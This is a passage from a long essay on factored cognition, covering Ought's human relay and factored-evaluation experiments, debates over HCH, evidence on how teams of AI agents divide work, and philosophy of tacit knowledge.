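The players' skills also varied widely. Ought notes that some of them couldn't have solved these problems even alone, which makes it hard to tell when splitting up the work caused a failure. Since most of the players were strangers, they couldn't be confident in the code they received. To do well as a group, players also had to spend less of each turn on the problem and more on helping the next player, and they usually needed several turns to learn this.

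A hand-off can also do harm. Goldhaber and Evans mention related research in which people learned to use a tool and could tell the next person only a little about it. When they passed on a theory of how the tool worked, the next person sometimes did worse. The researchers speculated that the theory made people stop experimenting too soon.

### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to produce answers by splitting questions to asking them to judge answers, an approach it called *factored evaluation*. For instance, a participant would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a question about a sentence's nouns, rather than list the nouns.

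In *What we do and why* (2019), Ought gives several reasons for the change. Answering any interesting question took an extremely large tree. If experts can already answer a question, there is little point in rebuilding their skill out of small steps. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. The new experiments therefore bear on whether a tree could check an expert's answer.

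Ought set this up as a game. A judge has to say what a reviewer thinks of an album, but may read no more than 650 characters, which is too few for the whole review. Two experts who have read the whole review each give an answer, one honest and the other plausible but wrong. The judge can ask them up to six questions. Both experts answer each question, and again one of them tries to mislead. A different judge then decides which reply to believe, by the same process. The experts can't misquote the review, so a quotation should eventually settle every dispute.

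Ought couldn't show that this worked reliably. One tree, which Ought calls an extreme example, grew to 42 subquestions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people. After more than two months, its top-level question still had no answer. Ought responded by letting the two experts agree to follow a single branch of the tree and concede the rest. This saves a lot of work but assumes the experts can tell where they really disagree.

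Ought had hoped that people trying to win would find good strategies, but many of the strategies they found depended on the rules of the game or the habits of music reviewers. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, came up with one of the more general strategies, in which the judge always begins by asking the experts how to choose between their answers and then follows the procedure they give. Ought thought this and several other strategies were promising but that none was sufficient.

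Ought concluded that a few people would need to concentrate on strategies rather than work on them a little here and there. So the skill of splitting problems may itself be hard to build up from small contributions. Factored cognition could still work, because a few people could develop a strategy and teach it to everyone else, but somebody has to do some long, unsplit thinking first.

### Arguments about film reviews

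Ought's next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used a simpler task and measured the results more carefully. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then wrote an argument for the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotes to support them. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step.

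The judges never saw the review. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and said how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and said how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed. For comparison, Ought also had people judge the claim alone, and the claim with quotes but no subclaims. Its analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

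| What the judges had | True claims they accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All claims they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step per judge | 42% | 91% | 69% |

With subclaims and quotes, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. They were right 69% of the time, a modest improvement over the 51% they would have scored by rejecting everything.

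The figures also depend on the rule Ought used to combine the judgments, which it chose after seeing the data. For the last row of the table, a step failed if its 1st-percentile judgment was below 23%. With about seven judges per step, this roughly means that one sceptic could reject a step that all the others believed. When Ought used the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%, the share of accepted claims that were true fell to 60%, and the judges got 59% of all claims right. With the median and a pass mark of 75%, they got 55% right.

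Giving one sceptic a veto makes some sense, because the judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. On most steps their average judgment was above 50%, even when the expert thought the claim was false. But Ought picked the rule to suit 49 arguments, so it might not suit others, and Ought calls the method brittle.

The results also did not show a clear difference between arguments with subclaims and arguments with quotes alone. This is disappointing for factored cognition, which relies on bigger trees doing better than smaller ones. Ought thought that one layer of subclaims might not be enough to show a difference.

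Ought then went through the mistakes one by one. In one argument, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Ought describes the pattern in terms of probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quote and t the whole text of the review. Then:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

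The claim looks likely from the quote alone, but very unlikely after reading the rest of the review. For example, one of the characters turns out to be a college graduate. But hints like this were scattered through the review, and it was hard to fit enough of them into a 200-character rebuttal.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but because of its artistic treatment of history rather than its politics. The judges didn't notice that the argument was missing a link. The second expert couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotes and no quote from a review shows what the review leaves out. Absence was similarly hard to prove in set disjointness. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing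 evidence.

Judges also rejected true claims, often because the evidence for them was indirect. One film review describes small humiliations that a woman suffers, such as having a man in a bar give away the plot of the novel she is reading. No single sentence conveys much about how good the film is, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Ought examined 12 true claims that judges had rejected, and six of them rested on ambiguous or indirect evidence. The nurse's opinion of the bus depot may similarly rest on hundreds of home visits that each count for little on their own. The difference is that anyone can read the whole film review in a few minutes.

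Ought proposed using larger trees and letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, but it hadn't tried either. It also gave reasons not to generalise from the results. Its own employees wrote the claims and chose ones that suited arguments of this size. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, so they had more context than intended.

### Wentworth's case and the replies

Wentworth thinks all this was predictable. He made his case in August 2022 in what he called an uncharitable rant, warning that it conveyed his intuitions and not his considered judgement. He agreed with a reader who complained that such rants are one-sided and probably somewhat mistaken, but thought the benefits outweighed this. He describes HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Defenders of HCH often say its members would sincerely try to help and wouldn't play office politics. Wentworth replies that most real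 bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, and bureaucracies are still bad at many things. He thinks bureaucracies lack coordination and good *interfaces*, meaning ways to divide a problem so that people can work on the parts separately.

He also gives an example that doesn't depend on the relay. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in law would usually write a better contract than the two together. He has seen the same thing at technology start-ups, where a product designer who can write code does much better than a designer and a programmer working together. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he thinks they still have no good general solution.

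This is better evidence about tacit knowledge than the relay, because the owner and the lawyer can talk for as long as they like and the result still falls short. But it relies on Wentworth's experience and expectations, with no measured comparison. It also concerns matching an expert, so it doesn't show whether the owner could at least tell a good contract from a bad one.

An engineer who replied to Wentworth had seen much the same on design teams. Ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any one of them could, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. The engineer says this is because "all abstractions are leaky", meaning that a simple description of one part always leaves out something that matters to another. For example, sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, or to discover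 that the customer's requirements aren't quite what everyone thought. The engineer doubts that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could replace the ten, since none would understand the project well enough.

In Simon's terms, the laser and the algorithm are separate subsystems, but they affect each other more than they appear to. The team can't say in advance which details of one will matter to the other. So the engineers keep far more context than their own tasks seem to need, in case a colleague's problem turns out to involve their work.

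Another reader objected that companies do accomplish things by dividing work. Wentworth agreed that many problems divide well, and gave assembly lines as an example. But a hundred people working for a month have a hundred times as many hours as one person, so it's no surprise that they get more done. He wanted to know whether they could still do so if nobody did a large piece of the thinking. He added that if AI alignment contains even one subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial, the approach fails. This standard seems too strict for a system that can give one worker more time on such a subproblem.

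Before anyone played the relay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected it to go badly. His forecast was for a harder puzzle, which asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. Shlegeris had thought he would probably solve it in five hours. Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person, or over 250 hours (1,500 ten-minute turns). He thought it might well never finish unless one of the players was an expert who could solve the puzzle in a single turn.

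He was more hopeful about a 45-minute puzzle, though he thought the fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer. Since Goldhaber and Evans used puzzles that would take 20 to 90 minutes, their results don't test his figure of 50. But his forecast shows that someone could expect the relay to fail and still think factored cognition might work for AI.

Shah's reasons rest on three differences between AI copies and office workers. An AI trained for a task might simply do it, without a career of its own to advance. All the copies would use the same model, so designers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and every copy would follow it, whereas a human organisation has to train each person. There would also be far more workers. If each asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification represent a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or roughly 10³⁰.

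Wentworth wasn't impressed by the numbers, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also doubted that copies of people would be free of people's habits. He argued that a well-meaning worker deep in the tree might send up a catchy but wrong message, believing the person at the top urgently needs to hear it, and others might keep passing it on because it's catchy. But he accepted the argument about working out a protocol in advance. He said that if the whole case depends on it, researchers ought to make it central to their proposals and test it on people now.

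Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was relying too heavily on human institutions. Dai said economists attribute most of the inefficiency of firms and markets to people wanting different things, and asked why the problems of real organisations would remain in a tree where everyone has the same goals and there is unlimited free labour. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about twenty people broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He put this down to a lack of information about whose work was helping.

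A third participant gave an example from a shared house during the early pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating what each was allowed to do. Then they agreed on a price of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid, and the negotiations mostly stopped. Someone who wanted to see a friend could decide whether the visit was worth the price of its risk, without having to explain why it mattered.

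The housemates made sensible decisions together without ever putting their reasons into words. This is encouraging for factored cognition because it means a worker can sometimes contribute a judgement without passing on the context behind it. But the price only worked because everyone was honest about the risks they took and the house could estimate what an infection would cost. It's harder to see what the price would be for a clinic that won't open for years.

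Goldhaber concluded less from the relay than Wentworth did. When a reader asked what it had taught him about the larger question, he replied that it hadn't been "particularly informative". The groups had found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether this was because of the problems, the teams or the software. He had learned more about design, such as that a worker should be able to hide whatever the next person doesn't need to see.

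### What the experiments couldn't test

One researcher who followed Ought's work observed that Ought tended to choose experiments whose success would support a case for safety, rather than experiments whose failure would rule out factored cognition. Failure in the kind of experiment Ought favored is weak evidence against factored cognition, and even weaker when the workers have little time and practice.

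The relay used ten-minute turns throughout. If it takes nine minutes to catch up, one-hour turns would cut the slowdown from a factor of ten to less than 1.2, provided the notes didn't grow as well. Shlegeris had wanted to know from the start how turn length affected the slowdown. He guessed that ten-second turns would be hopeless and two-week turns much easier. Shah said later that he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems. A relay that compared several turn lengths on the same problems could have shown how the slowdown changes, and might have revealed whether some problems have a minimum turn length below which no chain can finish.

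Most players also had little practice, having worked on only a few problems, and Goldhaber and Evans thought they might improve with experience. A reader suggested that players should occasionally do nothing but reorganise the notes, and a participant replied that at least one group had thought of this independently and written it into the document. Ought began relays with regular teams at the end of 2018, but Goldhaber and Evans decided not to take the project further for the time being.

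Ought also couldn't test identical workers, because all its workers were people. Copies of one AI model would have the same skills and read a note in much the same way, so they could probably leave more out of their notes. They would also have the same blind spots, so 41 copies might all miss a bug for the same reason. Ought later moved on to language models, which *AMA Ought* describes as the basis of its research assistant, Elicit.

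Finally, Ought's experiments didn't measure how much it would help if a worker who got stuck could always ask an honest predecessor what a note meant. The relay app had a chat in which players could discuss strategies, but the hand-off consisted of notes and code. The judges of album reviews could question their two experts and still had trouble, but one of the experts was always trying to deceive them. In the 41-player chain, the person who wrote the faulty line might have spotted the mistake if somebody had asked what it was for.

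## How teams of current AI agents divide work

When Ought moved from people to language models, its developers began writing the splits themselves. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine in which a developer writes a short program of model calls, compares its answers with known correct ones, finds the step that failed, and splits or rewrites that step. One task was to work out from a paper what placebo a medical trial had used. The first version answered from the single paragraph that looked most relevant and described the placebo correctly for 5 of 20 trials. The final version drew on several paragraphs and got 13 right. On the easier question of whether a trial had used a placebo at all, accuracy over 48 trials rose from 71% to 98%. In all 14 of its errors on that question, the first version had missed the passage that stated the answer most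 clearly, so the problem was mostly missing context. But a plain search for words like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same question, and the developers could check every attempt against the right answers. This shows that people can build a good split for a task they already understand, which is less than factored cognition needs.

Teams of AI agents allow a cleaner test than Ought's relay did. An *agent* here is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a search engine and reading the results. If all the agents in a team run on the same weights, they have the same skills and general knowledge, and differ only in the text they have read since training. Researchers can also give one agent the same budget as a whole team and run both on the same tasks to measure how much dividing the work helped or hurt.

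### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In tests from 2025, the best reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

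Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle by giving each agent a single move to make. Their system works like this:

1. An agent receives the general strategy, the position of every disk and the previous move.
2. It returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The program throws the answer away if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
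4. More agents answer the same question independently, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position goes to the agents responsible for the next move.

Every agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and k was 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The voting is easy to analyse. Let p be the chance that one agent gets a move right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with each other. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through s moves without a mistake is:

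[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

Suppose an agent gets one move in a thousand wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short answers. With no voting (k = 1), the chance of finishing is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. The chance rises to 35% if a move needs a two-vote lead to be chosen, and to 99.9% if it needs a three-vote lead.

Voting works best on very small steps. If each agent had to make 10,000 moves in a row, two agents would agree only if every move matched, and one mistake would make an agent's whole sequence wrong. By the paper's formula, the same reliability would then cost more than 10,000 times as much.

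The puzzle suits this treatment because its whole state fits in a short message. Each of the 20 disks is on one of three pegs, and the disks on a peg can only be stacked in order of size, so there are 3²⁰ possible positions, about 3.5 billion, and 32 bits are enough to specify any of them. Apart from the last move, how the disks reached their current position doesn't matter. The hand-off at move 900,000 is therefore as short as the one at move 10, whereas the notes in Ought's relay could take a whole turn to read. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks.

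Copies of one model mostly didn't make the same mistakes, so voting could correct them. In two separate runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. A few moves were oddly hard, though, and one took 18 rounds to settle. Throwing out long answers helped here, because answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten.

The main limitation is that the agents never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt because they wanted to test execution separately from what they call insight, though they note that models usually suggest the same strategy when asked. They have begun having some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on them, and report promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split finely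 enough. Choosing a site for a clinic may be one, because no one can write down the problem's complete state in 32 bits, and two sensible workers might give different answers without either making a mistake.

### Where teams gained and where they lost

Most work is less tidy than the Towers of Hanoi. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four kinds of team:

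- *Independent*: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- *Centralized*: an orchestrator hands out subtasks and reads the reports.
- *Decentralized*: the agents debate with each other in rounds.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also talk among themselves.

The centralized team is the closest of these to a question tree. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same throughout. They also matched the total number of reasoning rounds, so each member of a team got fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The table gives average success rates.

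| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Everyday office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). The average effect of using a team, across all tasks and kinds of team, was almost zero. The results in the last two rows of the table are less certain than the others because Kim and colleagues tested only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team.

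The financial questions divided well. To assess a merger, one agent could read the news, another the company's filings, and a third could look at the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others. An agent working alone tended to run out of rounds before it had searched widely enough.

Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three steps: looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in the grid, and crafting. The centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent, which did the crafting, was useful. Kim and colleagues scored the complexity of each set of tasks, and finance and Minecraft were almost equal, at 0.41 and 0.42, but they differed in how much each step depended on the one before.

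A defender of amplification could reasonably object that these teams had to share a fixed number of rounds and use some of them to talk, while HCH assumes unlimited labour. The Minecraft result is therefore better evidence about efficiency than about what a team could eventually do. But the finance teams worked under the same limit and still gained a great deal.

Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to make results worse. Office tasks are a partial exception, since decentralized teams improved slightly on a single-agent baseline of 63%. The full statistical model behind the rule picks the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, but explains only 37% of the variation in success, so it is decent for choosing a team but poor for predicting how well that team will do. The newest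 AI models in the study date from 2025. Stronger models will pass 45% on more of these tasks, which by this rule would leave fewer tasks where teams help, unless people give them harder work.

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, and that an orchestrator that checks the work reduces this to 4.4. They based these estimates on how many extra tokens the agents used when coordination broke down. But independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of only about 1.2. The token-based measure also had no significant effect on success once they allowed for other factors.

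Bigger teams have drawbacks too. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for a similar pattern among agents that build applications together. The number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose, while total use kept climbing. The token counts don't measure the quality of the applications, so they don't show that a team of eight builds the best ones.

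### Reading together and writing alone

In June 2025, two AI companies published seemingly opposite advice. Both were describing their own products, and outsiders could not rerun their internal tests, so their accounts are most useful for the reasons they give.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search, assigns parts of it to subagents working in parallel, and reads their results. It can then create more subagents if needed. The lead ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's own research test, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

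The team also used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, going by Anthropic's count that a single agent uses about 4 times as many as a chat and a team about 15 times as many as a chat. On a separate test of web research, the number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the 90.2% gain may come from using more tokens. But a single agent can't always make good use of more tokens. Anything in the lead agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens gets cut off, so it saves its plan to a separate memory at the start. Splitting the search gives each subagent a fresh context, and the lead reads only the results.

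Anthropic warns against such teams for work where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and gives most coding as an example. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had coding in mind when he argued against them in the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. He repeated the argument in an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

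Yan's example is a clone of *Flappy Bird*, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds a background that looks like a *Mario* game, and another draws a bird from a different game. Both followed their instructions, which left out details that mattered.

Yan recommends giving subagents the full record of what the main agent has read and done, but he thinks this isn't enough when they work at the same time. Writing code involves many small choices about style, names and unusual cases, and a programmer makes most of them without noticing. Two subagents with identical context can still choose differently, and neither finds out until somebody combines their work. Yan's remedy was to have the agents work one after another, so that each could see what the last had decided. The record then grows too long for the model to handle, so Cognition trained a separate model to shorten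 it without losing the important details.

This problem is different from the ones in the clinic tree. The Access worker went wrong because it lacked a fact, but Yan's subagents can go wrong even when they have all the facts, because each one makes decisions that become new facts. Factored cognition usually avoids this by asking questions that have answers, such as how many people live in a neighbourhood, but the problem is harder to avoid when the job is to design something.

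The two companies disagree less than it seems. Anthropic's subagents read and report, and Yan noted that the designers of coding tools, including Claude Code, were careful to use subagents only for reading. Cognition (2026) announced in April that it had added a few kinds of agent team to Devin after all. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), one agent still does all the writing, while others review its code or give advice. In one arrangement, a small, fast model calls a larger, more expensive one when needed. This is encouraging for the idea that a team could check work it would not have produced itself, though a reviewer that catches bugs may not be able to judge whether the program was a good idea.

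### When one agent holds the missing fact

In the tests by Kim and colleagues, team members worked in a shared environment, so an agent that was missing a fact could often look it up. Psychologists have a stricter test for human groups, called the *hidden profile*. Each member gets some facts that everyone has and a few that nobody else has. The common facts point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts that individual members hold.

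In a hidden profile for the clinic, three agents might all know that the bus depot is cheap, central and quick to build on. One also knows that most patients want evening appointments, another that the street lights near the depot switch off at eight, and the third that the last bus to the eastern estates leaves at seven. None of these three facts seems important alone, but together they suggest that patients who come in the evening would have to walk home in the dark.

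Each agent could easily send the others a list of everything it knows, but it is harder to realise that a particular fact is worth mentioning. Human groups often do badly because they spend their time discussing what they all already know. Yan sees a similar weakness in AI agents. He says that a good engineer keeps track of what a colleague knows and doesn't know, and that models in 2025 were still poor at this. Copies of one model would be good subjects for testing this, because any failure would have to come from how they passed on context.

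A related idea is for agents to pass on their internal states instead of text. When a language model reads, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer and stores them in a *cache* so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. Another copy of the model can load the cache and continue from there. Yan says caching was a core condition in the design of Cognition's system, and expects it to matter more as developers add subagents.

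Loading the cache saves the second copy time and computation. In an ordinary language model, the weights and the transcript determine the cache, so a copy that loads it ends up in the same state as if it had read the full transcript, and learns nothing beyond it. The copy may still learn much more than it would from a short summary, which leaves things out. A model with different weights couldn't use the cache without a trained translator between the two models.

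If an agent's weights stay fixed, its whole state on a task can be rebuilt from the text it has read and written, which was not possible for a human player who had left Ought's relay.

### Large teams in mathematics and biology

杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reports that on 25 November 2026 Google Research posted six mathematics papers, totaling 274 pages, from Cogentic, a multi-agent system that runs on the Gemini 4 model. One paper gives a method for finding approximate equilibria in two-player games that cuts the error from more than 1/3 to 1/5. Another slightly improves a bound related to the log-rank conjecture, a well-known problem in communication complexity. According to Google's notes, Cogentic started from the problem statements and no human mathematician took part.

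About a week later, Google DeepMind posted two more papers, which Daniel Walker covers in Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). In some number systems, a number can break down into primes in more than one way, and the class group measures the extent of this. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted what class groups look like on average. Mathematicians had known since 1971 that one such average, for the prime 3, is exactly 2. The main paper proves that the average for the prime 5 is also exactly 2.

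新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) names a single human collaborator, Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, who worked with Cogentic and a second team of agents called Aletheia2. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems of both papers in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, and they all passed.

Mathematics is unusually easy to divide, for two reasons. First, a lemma can take fifty pages to prove and one line to state, and anyone who uses it can ignore the proof, which makes it a good subproblem by the length test. Second, when an agent writes its proof in Lean, Lean can check whether it is right, much as Simon's faulty safe clicks when a dial is in the right place. An orchestrator therefore doesn't need to trust the agent or understand the proof.

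These proofs show that the teams succeeded, but not how much the division of labour contributed, since a single agent on the same model might have succeeded with the same amount of computation. Measuring that contribution would require comparing the two, as Kim and colleagues did on easier tasks.

Anthropic has used a much larger team in biology. *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences and identified an unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers then tested it in the laboratory. A search like this is easy to divide because an agent can notice something odd in one stretch of DNA without knowing what the others are seeing, and can report it in a sentence.

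It is less clear how much people steered the search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". But a biologist who gives even high-level direction, such as where to look and what would count as strange, may be supplying judgement that took years to learn. The function of the enzyme system is still unknown, so nobody can yet say how good the choice was.

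### Which tasks divide, and what the agents already share

Teams do well when the parts of a task can be done independently, as with the financial questions and the search for enzymes. It helps if a single agent would run out of room or time, which justifies the extra contexts. Hand-offs must be short, or every agent needs access to the same files. There must also be a way to recognise a good partial result, whether by voting, running a proof checker or looking at the evidence. Teams do badly when each step depends on the details of the last, or when several agents make decisions that have to fit together.

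On this basis, a team of agents could probably collect the facts for the clinic decision very well. Bus routes, land prices and flood records can be looked up separately, and each search gives a short answer that someone can check. The team would be weaker at choosing the site, because the considerations interact and there is no test for the right choice.

None of this answers the objection about the nurse, because these tests don't pose the tacit-knowledge problem. In the Towers of Hanoi run and in the comparisons by Kim and colleagues, the agents in a team were copies of one model, so they all shared whatever it had learned in training but couldn't put into words. Anthropic's lead agent and subagents had different weights, but their training was over before the search began, and neither model gained any skill on the job that the other lacked. Everything an agent learned about its task came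 to it as text, so in principle it could pass all of it on as text.

The nurse and the Access worker are in the opposite position, since they can read the same files but only she has worked in the district. Testing that difference would require models with different weights. Researchers could train one model on thousands of past decisions in a district, and their results, until it was clearly better at siting clinics than the original. They could then give a team of untrained copies a large budget and let them question the trained model freely, to see whether they could match its decisions or at least spot its bad ones. Copying the trained weights into every worker would make the task easier, but it would remove the difference being tested.

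The failures reported here are more relevant to the nurse's case than the successes. Yan's subagents built parts that didn't fit together, despite having the same training, and the Minecraft teams lost to single agents even though their members had identical skills. Workers who also lacked the expert's experience would presumably find such tasks harder still.

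## What tacit knowledge is, and how much of it can be written down

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. The nurse, for example, knows something about her district that no file contains. Perhaps nobody has asked her the right questions, and a patient interviewer could get her knowledge into the tree. Or perhaps it can't be put into words for someone who hadn't made the home visits.

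### Attending to one thing and relying on another

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher of science, did the most to promote the idea of tacit knowledge. He opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge second stab* (2020), a draft entry for a collection on implicit knowledge, points out that Polanyi soon admitted it isn't easy to say exactly what this means.

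His best-known example is the bicycle. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, says he can ride one without being able to tell how he keeps his balance. Physics can tell part of it. A rider who leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed v has to steer along a curve of radius:

r = v² / (g tan θ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second, a rider who leans 5 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, and at half that speed, about 7 metres. Polanyi gave a version of this rule in an earlier book and said that nobody could ride by it. The rider has no time for the calculation, and the rule leaves out other relevant factors.

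Polanyi explains such cases by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on features such as the shape of the nose and the spacing of the eyes, usually without being able to list them. In *Logic of tacit inference*, he calls the features the *proximal* term and the face the *distal* term, and says that people attend from the features to the face. Attending to what one normally relies on can disrupt a skill. A pianist who starts watching her own fingers may be unable to go on playing.

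Polanyi also saw that how much people can tell depends on the means they have of telling it. A witness who can't describe a face may still put together a fair likeness from a police collection of printed noses and mouths. This is rather like factored cognition, since the police split the face into small questions and the witness answers each one. Polanyi pointed out that the witness still can't say how she matches a printed nose to the one she remembers. The police don't need to know how she does it, but they do need her there to make the matches.

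### Whether skill consists of facts

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had already made a stronger claim in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He thought that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing facts or rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs his main argument in several ways, one of which goes roughly like this:

1. Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
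2. Suppose that this knowledge consists of knowing some fact or rule.
3. To use a fact or rule, people must first consider it.
4. But considering a rule is also something people do, so they must know how to do that, which means considering another rule first, and so on forever.

On these assumptions nobody could ever begin. People obviously do begin, so Ryle rejects step 2.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing how* (2001) that step 1 is true only of things people do on purpose. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, unlike a clumsy person who trips. Considering a fact is often unintentional too. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deciding to think about it, so the regress stops there.

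Later philosophers revived Ryle's regress argument by dropping the idea of purpose. People can apply a rule well or badly even when they do it automatically. Someone who knows a hundred sound maxims may still pick the wrong one for a particular case, and if picking well takes further maxims, the regress starts again. Stanley's side answers that a good choice can be evidence of knowledge without being guided by further knowledge. In *Against Intellectualism*, Alva Noë doesn't defend Ryle's original argument, but suggests that a similar one succeeds.

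A simpler objection is that someone can know all the relevant facts and still lack the skill. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and says, "That is a way you could swim too." The pupil correctly believes this but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson say that the pupil knows the fact in the wrong way, and that a swimmer knows it under what they call a practical mode of presentation. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this doesn't solve the problem, and other critics find the notion obscure.

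Whether know-how consists of facts matters less for hand-offs than one might expect. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) holds that learning to swim is learning facts about swimming, but that people can't always learn a fact from a book, because they can't acquire some ways of thinking about a thing from description alone. So the nurse's knowledge might consist entirely of facts and still be impossible to convey fully in a message.

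The regress also shows at most that written instructions have to end in something the reader can already do, which is no reason to think that most skill can't be written down. A recipe that says to fold in the egg whites is complete only for a cook who knows how to fold. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify practical modes of presentation by comparing them to computer programs, which break a task down into the smallest operations a system can carry out. Each branch of HCH must likewise end in a question that a person can answer directly.

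### Unsaid, or unsayable

The sociologist Harry Collins thought Polanyi had made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. Kiesling notes in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* that Collins sorts it into three kinds.

- *Relational* knowledge is unsaid because of how people stand to each other. They keep secrets, misjudge what a listener needs to hear, or don't realise that something they do is important. Commoncog, a website about expertise, says that people could in principle make all of it explicit with enough time and effort, though researchers who study experts at work often need weeks or months.
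- *Somatic* knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. Scientists may be able to describe it, as they can describe balancing on a bicycle, but a learner can't put the description to use.
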